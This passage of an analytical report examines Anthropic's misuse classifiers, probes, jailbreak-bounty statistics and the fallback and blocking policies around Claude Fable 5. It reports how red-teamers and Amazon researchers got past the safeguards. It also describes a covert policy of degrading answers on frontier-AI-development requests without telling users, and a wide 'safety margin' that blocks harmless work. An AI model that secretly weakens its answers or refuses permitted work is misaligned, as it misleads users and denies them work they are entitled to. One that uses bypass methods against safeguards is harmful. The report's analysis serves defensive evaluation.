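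Attacks of this kind also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of advanced science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. An attacker who gets past the classifiers may therefore get a poor answer. But the difference between the two results is worrying, because it suggests that someone could find an attack that damages the answers less.

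Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which reads the model's reply together with the request. It first checks the request alone. As the model writes, it checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the whole conversation, and it can stop the reply partway through.

The researchers compared this classifier with their own implementation of the older design. Attackers tried to get answers to eight questions about weapons, and language models graded the answers against a list of key details. An answer counted as harmful if it contained at least half as many of those details as an answer from a model without safeguards. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions.

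Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design over 695,000 queries. Four of them worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the attackers' estimates. Attackers found two in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries. One of those worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the older pair because a larger model had to process every reply. It refused 0.038% of real requests, compared with 0.073% for the older design.

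### Two stages

To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier screens each exchange and sends the ones it flags to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because flagged exchanges are checked again rather than refused immediately.

The first-stage classifier passes about 10% of traffic to the larger classifier and uses about a third as much compute per exchange. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit per exchange, the cascade averages about 0.33 units for the first stage and 0.1 for the second, or 0.43 in total. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that total because it runs on every exchange.

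The two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from the newer second-stage classifier rather than the cascade, since that classifier alone used three times less compute than the old one. The system refused 0.036% of real traffic.

Attackers in the bounty programme found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, and none of the five worked on all eight questions. According to a footnote in the paper, expert attackers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

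### The probe and classifier together

The final system replaces the first stage with a linear probe, which reads activations from every layer of the model it protects and takes almost no compute to run. The probe has to give a score while the model is still writing, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score throughout that paragraph.

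The researchers therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and give each position t a weight in the training loss:

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ exp(z_s)

Here z_t is the averaged score at position t, and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. If three positions in a harmful exchange score −4, −4 and 5, the last gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so training barely penalises the probe for treating the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same formula puts nearly all the weight on the most confident false alarm, so training penalises that alarm heavily.

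On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier attacks, the probe missed about 1.4% of harmful answers. This was nearly as good as the classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The attackers had contributed nothing to the training data, but they were not attacking the probe.

The probe and the classifier also made fairly different mistakes, and a combination of the two did better than either alone. When the probe flags an exchange, the system runs the classifier and combines the two scores:

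z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the result is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. If the classifier gives −1 instead, the result is 0.65. With a threshold of 0, the system would block only the second exchange.

In a test on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests. It ran in the background, so its decisions did not affect users. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

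Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 queries on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. It worked on at least six of the eight questions, as every high-risk vulnerability does, but not on all eight. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that nobody found a universal jailbreak. That conclusion depends on the definition, because elsewhere the paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that works consistently on a majority of the questions.

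Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text, because an attacker can manipulate a model's output more easily than its activations. The bounty result is consistent with this, but the tests on Gemini are a reason for caution. An attacker also has to defeat only the first stage, as in Anthropic's earlier cascades.

During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software surrounding the classifiers could create effective jailbreaks, regardless of how accurate the classifiers were.

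### How much the counts can show

Anthropic ranks the four systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries. The counts are so small that luck could explain much of the ranking. The Poisson distribution describes how the number of rare, independent events varies by chance. If the average number is λ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

At the older design's rate of 13 in 695,000, the exchange classifier's 226,000 queries would produce an average of 4.2 vulnerabilities. The probability of finding two or fewer is then

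e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.015 × 14.0 ≈ 21%

Even if the exchange classifier were no better than the older design, about one in five rounds of testing would produce a result at least this good.

The same formula gives a 95% interval for each system. For a count of two, the lower end is an average of 0.24, at which two or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end is an average of 7.2, at which two or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 226,000 queries gives 0.1 to 3.2 vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries. The last two columns of the table are calculated this way from the paper's counts.

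| System | Cost, older design = 100 | Real requests refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 | 1.87 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.88 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.88 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.51 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

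All four intervals overlap. A true rate of 1.5 per 100,000, for example, would be consistent with every result in the table.

The systems may differ in robustness even though their intervals overlap, and pooling the data gives somewhat stronger evidence of progress. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries. If all four systems were equally robust, the older design would account for at least 13 of the 21 vulnerabilities only about 4.5% of the time. So the newer systems are probably better as a group, but they can't be ranked against one another from these data.

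These intervals are too narrow. Attackers refine an idea over many queries, so the queries are not independent, and one talented person can change the result. Conditions also changed between rounds. Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, changed the rewards and gave attackers more help before testing the two-stage system, and the classifiers protected different Claude models. If the extra help and better rewards had any effect, they should have made the later systems look worse.

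A bounty that turns up no universal jailbreak is only limited evidence that a system is robust. No participant in the two-stage system's bounty found an attack that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks. Testers also found no such attack on the final system, but they made only about a third as many queries.

The reduction in computation is much better established, because it doesn't depend on a few rare events. The fall in refusals is less clear. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the first figure comes from the 2025 study. Compared with the researchers' own implementation of the older design, the rate fell by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused fewer requests than the final one. Differences in traffic between the protected models may explain part of this.

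### Claude Fable 5

Anthropic used a similar design to prevent misuse of Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. According to the *System Card* (2026), Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which has exceptional hacking skills and was available only to vetted partners. Fable 5 adds classifiers for cybersecurity and other risky subjects, and an older model usually answers the requests they flag. As in the earlier system, a probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier. Anthropic weighted the training data towards long tasks in which the model uses software tools, because it considered those the most likely route to widespread abuse.

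The classifiers did well when nobody tried to evade them. In a test of writing attacks against a web browser's software, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. They took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the model could have done some of the work before they stopped it.

The company expected the classifiers to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts", but not to resist deliberate attack perfectly. It planned to update them quickly if a universal jailbreak, here meaning one that unlocks most or all hacking tasks, became public.

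According to ITPro's *Anthropic just launched Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic said at the launch that more than 1,000 hours of bounty testing had produced no universal jailbreak and that outside testing organisations had found none either. A public competition that began before the release used similar safeguards on another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and had received about 100,000 attempts by 5 June.

The UK AI Security Institute made partial progress. Within a few hours, its testers found a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a harmful task, but could not reliably get it to complete a long one. The Institute called these results interim and warned against comparing them with its tests of other models, because it had little time and had to adapt its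 methods to long tasks. The results are still more informative than the bounty's headline because they show how far skilled attackers got and how quickly.

### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models, barring access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

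According to Anthropic, the method let Fable 5 identify some software vulnerabilities and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration. The company has an obvious interest in describing the jailbreak as minor, but its comparison addresses how much an attacker gains from getting past the detector, which a count of jailbreaks does not.

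Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic said at the time that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. In its earlier *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, it had predicted that people would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually.

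The 99% figure measures resistance to an attack that Anthropic already had when it trained the classifier. It therefore shows that the company can block a known attack, but is much weaker evidence that the classifier will resist a new one. Fast repairs are still valuable, because a detector that someone defeats once a month may be acceptable if the developer notices and fixes it within hours, but not if the attack works unnoticed for weeks.

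The dispute also exposed the lack of an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale from 0 to 4, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score depends on four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- how many different tasks it works on
- how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack
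- how easily someone else could obtain it

A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, whatever its other features. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but today it would score 0 because every security scanner can detect the flaw.

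Outside scrutiny of later models has been less complete. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK AI Security Institute did not get to test the successor model, released as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, before launch. The institute can still find weaknesses after launch, but users already have access by then.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, delaying some launches, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited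 its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

The pause could be justified even if the classifiers had not become worse. A more capable model gives an attacker more for each successful jailbreak, so a failure rate that is tolerable for one model may be too high for its successor. Suppose a developer accepts an expected harm of 1 unit a year and attackers find four serious jailbreaks a year, so that each can do at most 0.25 units of harm on average. If the next model makes each jailbreak ten times as harmful, the developer needs classifiers that let through a tenth as many, or some other way to limit the damage.

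Showing that such classifiers work would also take far more testing. If attackers find no high-risk vulnerability in n queries, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such vulnerabilities per query is about 3/n. Showing that the true rate is below 0.1 per 100,000 would therefore take about 3 million queries with no vulnerability found, about 15 times as many as the final weapons classifier faced.

### Results by type of detector

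The table gives the most demanding test of each kind of detector among the studies discussed so far.

| Detector | Strongest test | Result | Not covered by the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty scores | Ordinary variation: new tasks and longer answers | Semantic entropy's AUROC was 0.51 to 0.76 across four models | People trying to make a model confidently wrong |
| Anomaly detectors that read activations | A model trained to escape a probe | A simple detector did not reliably flag the model | More elaborate detectors |
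| Attribution to trusted examples | A model trained to escape a different detector | AUROC of 1.000 | Training against this method |
| Probes alone | A model trained to escape the probe | The model escaped, and adding more probes did not help | A long bounty against a deployed probe |
| Exchange classifier | Adaptive attacks, 226,000 queries | Two high-risk vulnerabilities, one of which worked on all eight questions | As many queries as the older design faced |
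| Two-stage classifiers | Adaptive attacks, including experts with automated tools | Five high-risk vulnerabilities in the bounty; outside experts found universal jailbreaks | Subjects other than weapons |
| Probe and classifier, weapons | Adaptive attacks, 198,000 queries | One high-risk vulnerability, which did not work on all eight questions | Enough queries to show that it beats the earlier systems |
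| Probe and classifier, hacking (Fable 5) | Adaptive attacks by bounty hunters and government experts | No universal jailbreak by 30 June 2026; partial success within days | Months of sustained expert attack |
| Circuit breakers | Fine-tuning by someone who has the weights | Almost no protection against the most effective tampering | Fine-tuning combined with dangerous documents in the prompt |
| Confessions | Tasks designed to provoke misconduct | Unconfessed misconduct in 4.4% of answers | A model rewarded for hiding misconduct in its confession |

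## What should happen when the alarm goes off?

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer most of the requests that a classifier blocked. For one category of blocked requests, it instead weakened Fable's own answer without telling the user, but it stopped doing this within two days after users objected.

### Ending and resuming

As in ordinary software, the handlers available for a language model range from ones that end the program to ones that let it resume.

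| Handler | Counterpart in software | Cost of a false alarm | Danger left after a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the session | The program ends | The user loses the conversation and any unfinished work | The user can open a new session |
| Refuse the request | One routine fails and the code that called it carries on | The user gets no answer | The user can reword the request |
| Retry | The routine restarts | A short delay | The new answer may be just as bad |
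| Run a second check | The handler tests whether the fault is real | A short delay and extra computation | Whatever the second check misses |
| Use a weaker model | The program resumes with a substitute value | A worse answer | Whatever the weaker model can do |
| Ask a person | The program pauses | A long delay and the reviewer's time | The reviewer's mistakes |
| Log only | The program raises a flag and continues | Some loss of privacy | All the immediate harm |

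The right response depends on what raised the alarm. Retrying makes sense when errors vary between attempts, but not when the model gives the same dangerous answer every time. An uncertain model should pass the problem to a stronger model or a person, as in the stopping rule that Davidov and colleagues tested. A request for help with a cyberattack should instead go to a model that is worse at cyberattacks.

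Logging suits harm that builds up over many requests, because the operator may still be able to close the account in time. Logging doesn't prevent harm caused by a single answer. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that Anthropic sorts security-related prompts into ones to allow, monitor or block.

The handler also affects how sensitive the detector can be. Suppose a dangerous answer from the strong model does 1,000 units of harm, and the weaker model could do only 200. Refusing a harmless request costs the user 10 units, and switching to the weaker model costs 1. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, the expected costs are:

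- answer as normal: 1,000p
- switch to the weaker model: 200p + (1 − p)
- refuse: 10(1 − p)

Switching to a weaker model has a lower expected loss than answering when p, the probability that the request is dangerous, is above about 0.12%. Refusing has a lower expected loss than switching when p is above about 4.3%. If the system could only answer or refuse, it should answer until p reached about 1%. With a weaker model available, the alarm can go off at about an eighth of that probability, so the detector misses fewer dangerous requests.

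### Why Fable 5 falls back

At launch, Opus 4.8 answered requests that the classifiers flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct alarms, so it isn't a false-alarm rate.

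Anthropic preferred fallback to refusal because it considered a response from Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal", according to a passage quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. The company wanted to release the model quickly and knew that its classifiers would flag many harmless requests. With fallback, users who made those requests would still get a response.

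Fallback also suits the danger these classifiers guard against. Anthropic was mainly worried about what Fable could do that other available models could not. For example, Anthropic wants to stop Fable from finding software vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't find, but is happy for it to find and fix the rest. An attacker who gets an answer from Opus instead loses that extra ability, while a student with a harmless question may hardly notice the difference.

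The argument doesn't work for content that no model should produce. Opus therefore has its own safeguards, which can block a request that Fable's classifiers have already blocked. Much as in the three-way rule above, ordinary requests get a normal answer, doubtful ones get a weaker answer and the worst are refused.

A false alarm can lead to more than one weaker answer. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. After that, the flagged request may set off the alarm again if it is still in the conversation. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch.

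Users can turn off automatic switching. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user chooses whether to edit the message or send it to a weaker model. This is a limited form of asking a person, because the person who decides is the one whose request caused the alarm.

### A safeguard that users could not see

The classifiers' fourth target was help with developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic says it was concerned about speeding up other developers who might not have matching safeguards.

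At first, these requests had no fallback and no notice. According to the original system card, quoted in Interconnects, the safeguards would limit Fable's effectiveness by changing the prompt, steering its activations or applying light fine-tuning. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports Anthropic's estimate that these safeguards would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The 5% figure measures something different, the share of sessions with a visible fallback.

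*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave a technical argument for hiding the intervention. Users who can see a block can reword a request until it gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one gives attackers no such feedback, so the company could aim it at a narrower set of requests, with very few false alarms, and release the model sooner.

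The argument is sound but incomplete, because hiding the alarm makes each false alarm worse. A researcher who gets a visible block can use another model, but one who unknowingly gets a deliberately weakened answer may build on it for weeks or conclude that a good idea doesn't work.

The harm also extends beyond the 0.03%. Anyone doing related work who gets a poor answer has to wonder whether the model is bad at the task or holding back. Outsiders also can't check a claim that false alarms are rare, because the people affected don't know they have anything to report.

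Critics objected within hours of the release. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and writes Interconnects, argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without notifying him is misaligned, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier as it did for other subjects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Goldman also reports a different complaint from Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who said that Anthropic would increase its lead by using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

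Anthropic soon told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests about frontier model development would now fall back to Opus 4.8, and users would be able to see when this happened. The change answered Lambert's question but not Howard's objection, since the restriction remained. Willison welcomed the change but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely. Lambert credited the company for acting fast but thought it had not fully restored trust.

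In its statement, quoted in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic said that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. Any increase may have been temporary, since by September 2026 Anthropic listed frontier model development among the categories where it measured the fewest false alarms. In June, it had shown only that it didn't have a precise visible safeguard ready, not that one was impossible to make.

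### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. For cybersecurity, Anthropic divides requests into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Intended treatment by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block until the company can identify legitimate users |
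| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

A margin between the blocking threshold and the scores of clearly harmful requests gives some protection against jailbreaks. Suppose clearly harmful requests score at least 0.8 and the classifier blocks everything above 0.5. If an attacker finds a disguise that lowers a request's score by 0.2, a harmful request that scored 0.8 now scores 0.6 and is still blocked. A borderline request that scored 0.6 now scores 0.4 and gets through, but it was probably harmless. If the classifier had blocked only scores of 0.8 or more, the same disguise would have let the harmful request through.

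Anthropic says the jailbreaks people had reported for Fable 5 by the end of June were minor ones of this kind. It had made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch. This protection burdens users whose harmless requests fall inside the margin, which is easier to justify when they get an answer from Opus than when they get nothing.

### The August biology update

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with a safety margin wide enough to block almost all biology queries, because the alternative was to delay the release for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

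Harmful and beneficial work are unusually hard to tell apart in this field. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, after isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A capable attacker can exploit this by presenting a dangerous task as ordinary research.

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a new classifier that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company had revised the classifier's written rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable could now interpret laboratory results, explain symptoms and help clinicians with more of their work.

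A developer could reduce fallbacks by 85% just by raising the classifier's threshold, but that would also let more dangerous requests through. Anthropic says the new classifier became better at separating harmless requests from dual-use ones, and says it checked that the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% figure can't confirm either claim, because it measures only how often the classifier triggered.

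Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5. Anthropic therefore does not recommend Fable for professional biology research or drug development.

### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, would intervene in 85% fewer medical and biology questions. The August figure was also 85%, so this may be the same improvement. Some users would also see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Customers had been complaining about interventions. The founder of a company that routes requests between models told Axios that its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of them.

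Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. Blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

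Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 may fall back to Opus 4.8 when someone asks for an exploit. Anthropic keeps Opus 4.8 as the cybersecurity fallback because the newer Opus models have cyber classifiers. In biology, Opus 5 answers without falling back, but the more capable Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on dual-use requests. The same model can therefore be the safe fallback in one subject and need a fallback in another. The arrangement needs continual upkeep because each new model may be too capable to serve as a fallback.

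### What a developer's program receives

When the model switches, a person using Claude in an app sees a notice and a label on the answer. A program using Anthropic's API has to read the same information from the response. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how this works.

A blocked request returns status code 200, which web servers send when a request succeeds. The `stop_reason` field contains "refusal", another field names the category, such as "cyber" or "bio", and a third gives a short explanation for a person to read. The category can be empty when the refusal doesn't match a named category.

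This is a flag in Kahan's sense, not an exception that interrupts the program. Suppose a hospital's software summarises 500 research papers overnight and has an error handler. A blocked paper causes no error, so the handler doesn't run, and the software may file an empty summary unless its programmer included a check of `stop_reason`. OpenAI's Guardrails library instead raises an exception, which is much harder to overlook.

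The API doesn't switch models unless the developer asks it to. With one setting, it retries a blocked request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that category. Developers can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order. If the fallback model is too busy, the API returns the original refusal, so a surge of false alarms can overload the fallback model and cause requests to be refused.

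The API response includes the name of the model that answered and marks the point where one model handed over to another. For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model. Those replies carry no handover mark, because no model declined the requests. A program that checks only for the mark will wrongly attribute them to Fable, so it needs to check the model's name every time.

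A stated reason helps honest users more than attackers if it is fairly general. A developer who is given the reason "cyber" knows which model to try next or which exemption to apply for, but doesn't learn which words set off the alarm. An attacker can still learn something from each block by trying many variations of a request. To discourage this, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything. It does this only for biology, frontier model development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, where it measures few false alarms. Harmless users who set off one of these alarms are charged too.

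### Work left unfinished

An alarm can go off when the model is halfway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output from a refusal. Otherwise a program might run half a script or publish half a safety warning. A similar error occurred on Ariane 5, when the main computer processed a failure report as flight data.

Fallback is more complicated because another model has to take over. If the program shows text as the model writes it, the user has already read part of the answer, so the fallback model continues from there. If the program waits for the whole answer, the API discards the partial text and the fallback model starts over. The second method is cleaner because a single model writes the final answer.

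On the next turn, the developer should also remove some of what the blocked model produced before the handover, including its reasoning and its requests to use the developer's tools. Anthropic recommends automatically resetting the conversation's context after a refusal, which stops the flagged material from setting off the alarm again.

None of this reverses actions that the model has already taken. Suppose an agent has moved half of a company's customer records to a new database when a classifier flags its next command for copying passwords. Refusing leaves the records split between the two databases, and a weaker model may not be able to follow the plan well enough to finish the move. Eiffel requires every handler to restore a consistent state before it retries or gives up, and the handler here has to do the same. The API can't do that, because only the developer's software tracks what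 the agent has changed. A developer could save a copy of the records before the agent starts, or have it make changes in batches that the software can undo.

### Benchmark scores

Fallbacks also make it harder to measure how good a model is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports on independent tests of Fable 5 at launch. In the ten tests that Artificial Analysis combines into one index, Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in Fable's place, and Artificial Analysis counted those answers towards Fable's score.

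Vals AI published two sets of scores for Fable, one that included fallback answers from Opus and one that counted every refusal as a failure. Fable's score on the overall index barely differed, at 75.14% with fallback and 74.92% without it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable scored 93.18% with fallback and ranked second, but scored 55.56% without it and ranked 94th.

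The 37.6-point gap roughly measures how much fallback helped users. It should equal the share of questions that Fable's classifiers blocked and Opus then answered correctly. The classifiers therefore blocked at least that share of these exam questions, and Opus answered most or all of the blocked ones correctly. Without fallback, users would have had a far worse science assistant than Anthropic's older model.

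Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks, reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks and Opus took over partway through. Claude Code, the app they used, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so they had to search the logs to find out which model had done the work. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% when Opus took over.

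The blended score estimates what a customer gets, while a score for Fable alone is closer to what the model can do. Neither stays valid for long, because Anthropic can adjust the classifiers without changing the model, as it did in August. Evaluators therefore need to report the date and the fallback rate with the score. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has added support for fallbacks to Inspect, its evaluation software. Inspect records which model produced each answer, according to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*.

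Logging also caused trouble. Anthropic required all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a reasoning test with secret questions, declined to run its verified evaluation on those terms.

### Appeals and exemptions

A user who thinks an alarm was wrong can report it through the app, and a developer can submit an appeal form. Anthropic uses the reports to improve its classifiers. This may help later users, but someone with a deadline needs an answer sooner. Editing the message and trying again is faster, though an attacker would do the same.

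A better classifier may not be enough for people whose work keeps setting off the alarm. Anthropic says a legitimate penetration test differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorisation. A detector that reads only the request can't determine either, so the company checks customers in advance. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) says that organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply through the company's Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs for access to Mythos, the same model as Fable without some of its safeguards.

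A developer can also offer part of the ability without giving full access to the model. Pogorelec reports that business customers outside the cyber programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether someone has fixed them.

Verification lets the toxicologist and the poisoner from the earlier example get different answers to the same question. It also shifts the risk of error from the classifier to the people who approve applications. A criminal who steals a verified account gets its permissions, so the operator still needs to monitor verified accounts. Because the life sciences programme is for organisations, a student or independent researcher with a legitimate question may have no exemption to apply for and so have to use the weaker model.

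## How many false alarms can a deployment tolerate?

Exemptions help people whose work keeps setting off the alarm, but most users will never apply for one. The detector's false-alarm rate determines how many of these users it interrupts needlessly. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how rare real attacks are.

### Base rates

If 10 of a service's million sessions are harmful, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 0.05% false-alarm rate catches nine of them. It also flags about 500 of the 999,990 harmless sessions, so only nine of the 509 alarms, or 1.8%, are real.

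In general, if b is the share of sessions that are harmful (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate:

share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When harmful sessions are this rare, detecting more of them hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Catching all 10 would raise it to 2.0%, while halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.5%. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0009%, or one in 111,000 harmless sessions.

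*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes this problem in computer security. In its example, a small site's computers write a million log records a day, and 20 of them come from intrusions (two intrusions, with ten records each). Even a detector that flagged all 20 would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. With a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

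Axelsson compared published test results with a target of 70% detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000. The anomaly detectors all had false-alarm rates at least ten times too high, while the best of the other detectors came close to the target. Axelsson suspected that one set of tests made the detectors look better than they were, because its harmless traffic varied too little.

An operator can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times. Two alarms can be much stronger evidence than one. Suppose one account in 100,000 is malicious. With the detector above, an alarm multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.0005 = 1,800, which makes the probability that the account is malicious 1.8%. A second, independent alarm would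 raise it to 97%. But a toxicologist who sets off the alarm once will probably do it again, so a second alarm often adds much less. Waiting also doesn't help when a single answer could do the harm.

### The cost of a mistake

A detector can be worth running even if 98% of its alarms are false. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, C_miss the harm that the handler would prevent, and C_false the cost of interrupting a harmless user. Staying silent costs p × C_miss on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

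p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a miss counts as a loss of 10,000 units and a needless refusal as a loss of 10, the system should refuse whenever the probability of harm is above 0.1%. If switching to a weaker model counts as a loss of 1 unit for a harmless user, the threshold for switching drops to 0.01%. A second check that the user never notices might count as a loss of 0.01 units, which lowers the threshold to 0.0001%. These figures assume that every handler prevents all the harm a miss would cause.

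The rule applies to the weakest alarms, those that barely cross the threshold, rather than to the average alarm. In the example with a million sessions, the detector raises about 56 false alarms for each harmful session it catches, so it is worth using if a miss is worse than 56 false alarms. But a stricter threshold might remove 400 false alarms and lose only one catch. Keeping the current threshold is then worthwhile only if a miss is worse than 400 false alarms.

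Nobody knows how much harm a catastrophe would do to within a factor of ten, and an error of that size moves the threshold by about the same factor. The rule still helps explain why Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions when it launched Fable 5. Its assessments indicated that the model could give a malicious user help unavailable anywhere else, so missing a harmful request could be catastrophic. Each false alarm did fairly little harm because blocked questions fell back to Opus.

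Even false alarms with fairly minor consequences do some harm. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's own results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. Fable scored 5.1 points lower, or about one task in 20, on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because its cybersecurity safeguards intervened. According to paddo, the affected tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

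### Long tasks

An agent working through a long task gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. If each harmless step sets off the alarm with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

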